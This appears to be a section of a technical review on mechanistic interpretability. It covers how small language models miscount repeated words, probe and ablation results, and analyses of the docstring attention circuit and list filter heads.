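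### Counting repeated words

Detecting a repeat is easier than counting repeats. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five language models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. As a control, the models also had to count ten different words. The correct answer is always 10:

| Model | Ten apples, separated by spaces | Ten apples, separated by commas | Ten different words, separated by spaces |
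|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When a banana replaced one of the ten apples, all five models gave the wrong number of apples. Venkatesh ran each prompt with ten random seeds, but the models always chose the highest-scoring token, so the seeds could not change the output and each entry in the table comes from a single prompt.

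Linear probes could predict the number of apples from the residual stream at the last token, even in the layers where the wrong answer formed. In the smallest Llama model, $R^2$ was above 0.99 from the first layer onward. Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly but fail to output it. However, each extra apple also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have detected the prompt's length instead. A better test would keep the length fixed and vary how many of the words are "apple".

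Venkatesh then used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer appears. In all three models that miscounted, an MLP about 85–93% of the way through the network writes it. In the smallest Llama model, the highest-scoring number changes from 12 to 8 in the MLP of layer 14. The paper describes this as overwriting the correct count, but the number was already wrong, and it was 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15.

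Ablating the MLP changed the answers:

| Copies of "apple" | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 1B, MLP output set to zero | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3B, MLP output set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama 3B, MLP output replaced with an average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The average came from prompts with ten different words. With this replacement, the 3B model's answers were never off by more than one, which is good evidence that the MLP causes much of its error. In the 1B model, removing the MLP corrected no wrong answers and made the one correct answer wrong, so other components must contribute to its errors.

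Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, reaches a similar conclusion with a design that better separates count from length. The prompts vary passage length, spacing and the number of other animals as well as the number of cats. Probes at the cat mentions still predicted the count almost perfectly. Garcia argues that the output matrix doesn't pick up the count because the count lies in a direction almost at right angles to the directions for the digits.

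The repair experiments suggest that the failure lies more in attention. Retraining only the output weights for nine digits raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 14% to 61% when it had to choose among those digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. Fine-tuning the query and value matrices of the attention heads gave 83% accuracy in free writing. In the repaired model, the count direction in an early layer was still almost at right angles to the digit directions, so that angle alone can't explain the failure. More likely, the attention heads had not brought the count to the last position in a usable form before the repair.

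Counting improves when a model writes out intermediate steps. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. Without written reasoning, some heads attend to all the records at once. On short texts, the median accuracy across 12 groups of models fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

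In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the residual stream at each record contains the record's running number, much like a rank. A regression predicted this number well, but the representations of neighbouring numbers overlapped so much that a simple classifier identified only 46% of the numbers correctly in Qwen3-8B and 40% in Gemma-4-E4B. Changing the activations along the regression's direction did not reliably raise or lower the answer.

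With written reasoning, the models list the records one at a time, and some heads attend mainly to the next record, which resembles the next-letter rule. The running numbers are then much easier to separate, with 98% classified correctly in Qwen3-8B. Retrieval is still imperfect, and the models make more mistakes as texts get longer.

A model can count copies of "apple" or records of one type by checking each item against a description in the question. To count distinct tokens, it also has to compare the items with one another.

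### The docstring circuit

The most detailed example of an attention-only language model performing several dependent steps comes from a four-layer model trained on English text and Python code. The model completes docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the start of a function. Suppose a function has the arguments `load, size, files, last`. Its docstring has one line per argument, each beginning with `:param`. After the lines for `load` and `size`, the model should write `files` after the next `:param`.

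A model could find this answer in at least three ways, which closely match the algorithms for writing a deduplicated list:

- It could look up `size` in the definition and copy the argument after it, as the RASP-L program does with the letter it has just written.
- It could notice that this is the third `:param` line and copy the third argument, which is retrieval by rank.
- It could rule out the arguments already described and choose the earliest one left, which is the next-letter rule.

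Researchers who analysed the model were fairly sure that it uses the first two methods to some degree. To isolate the first, they added arguments to the definition so that the other two methods would give wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 56%. They then located the heads by activation patching, replacing the argument names in different parts of the prompt with random words.

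| Layer | Head | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | At `size` in the docstring, stores that the preceding token was `param` |
| 2 | 1.4 | At the last `param`, finds `size` after the previous `param` and copies it |
| 2 | 1.4 | At the comma after `size` in the definition, copies `size` |
| 3 | 2.0 | At `files` in the definition, copies the information about `size` from the comma |
| 4 | 3.0 and 3.6 | At the last `param`, use the match on `size` to find `files` and copy it |

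Head 1.4 acts as an induction head in one place and roughly as a previous-token head in the other. The circuit relies on three levels of composition. The four-layer model could do the task, but a similar three-layer model could not. The researchers were less sure about head 0.2 than about the other heads.

Two supporting heads are especially relevant to deduplication. One of them, head 1.2, is a duplicate-token head. At an argument in the definition, it divides its attention between that argument and BOS. At the same argument in the docstring, it also attends to the earlier copy, which leaves less attention for BOS. The hand-built marking head works the same way. When the researchers varied head 1.2's attention, only the amount on BOS mattered. Less attention on BOS made the heads in layer 4 attend less to the repeated argument. The model therefore uses the mark to exclude a repeat from retrieval,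 but the effect is small, as corrupting the head's output at the docstring arguments lowered the right answer's lead by only 0.12 logits.

Head 0.4 gives almost every earlier token the same score, so its weight on BOS falls as the input gets longer. Head 1.4 uses this to attend more to the most recent docstring line. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns between two lines, head 1.4 attended more to the other line. Swapping the position embeddings had almost no effect. Head 0.4 resembles the hand-built counting head, except that it counts all tokens instead of first occurrences. It can't count head 1.2's marks because it is in an earlier layer.

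### How well does the docstring circuit hold up?

The researchers kept eight heads, including the two supporting ones and a head that mostly re-encodes the current token, and replaced the outputs of the rest with outputs from other prompts. The model still chose the right argument 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance. Keeping three more heads raised accuracy to 58%. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so some heads seem to make the right answer less likely.

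Later work confirmed the main heads but not the full set of connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) applied ACDC to the same model and recovered heads 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. It found the duplicate-token head, 1.2, only in larger circuits. When the researchers kept only the connections in the hand-drawn circuit, the right answer went from leading by 0.48 logits on average to trailing by 1.6. An automatically found circuit with 98 connections kept a lead of 0.32, so the hand-drawn circuit leaves out important connections.

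How well the circuit scores also depends on the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that the circuit scores much better when the connections left out of it are replaced with average values than with values from other prompts. The probability of the right answer also varies widely between prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to this circuit and others, and the circuits found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

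### The missing connection between marking and counting

Researchers have found heads that mark repeats, heads that use such marks to ignore tokens, and representations of how many items a model has passed. They have not found a language model that counts its own first-occurrence marks and then retrieves tokens by the resulting rank. The docstring model probably retrieves arguments by line number, but nobody has traced the heads responsible, and its definitions never repeat an argument.

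Larger models do store marks on list items for other purposes. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how Llama-70B picks items from a list, such as the only fruit. If the question comes after the list, certain heads carry a description like "is a fruit" in their queries and attend to the items that fit. Moving such a query into a prompt asking for a vehicle made the model choose the fruit in that list instead in 86% of cases. If the question comes first, the model relies more on marking each item as it reads.

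A language model could remove duplicates in the second way, by marking each item as new or not. But the heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found respond to meaning, and moving the query worked in only 4% of cases when the task was to find a rhyming word. Comparing each item with earlier ones would probably require different heads, such as the duplicate-token heads. It is unknown whether a language model connects those heads to a counter when it writes a deduplicated list.
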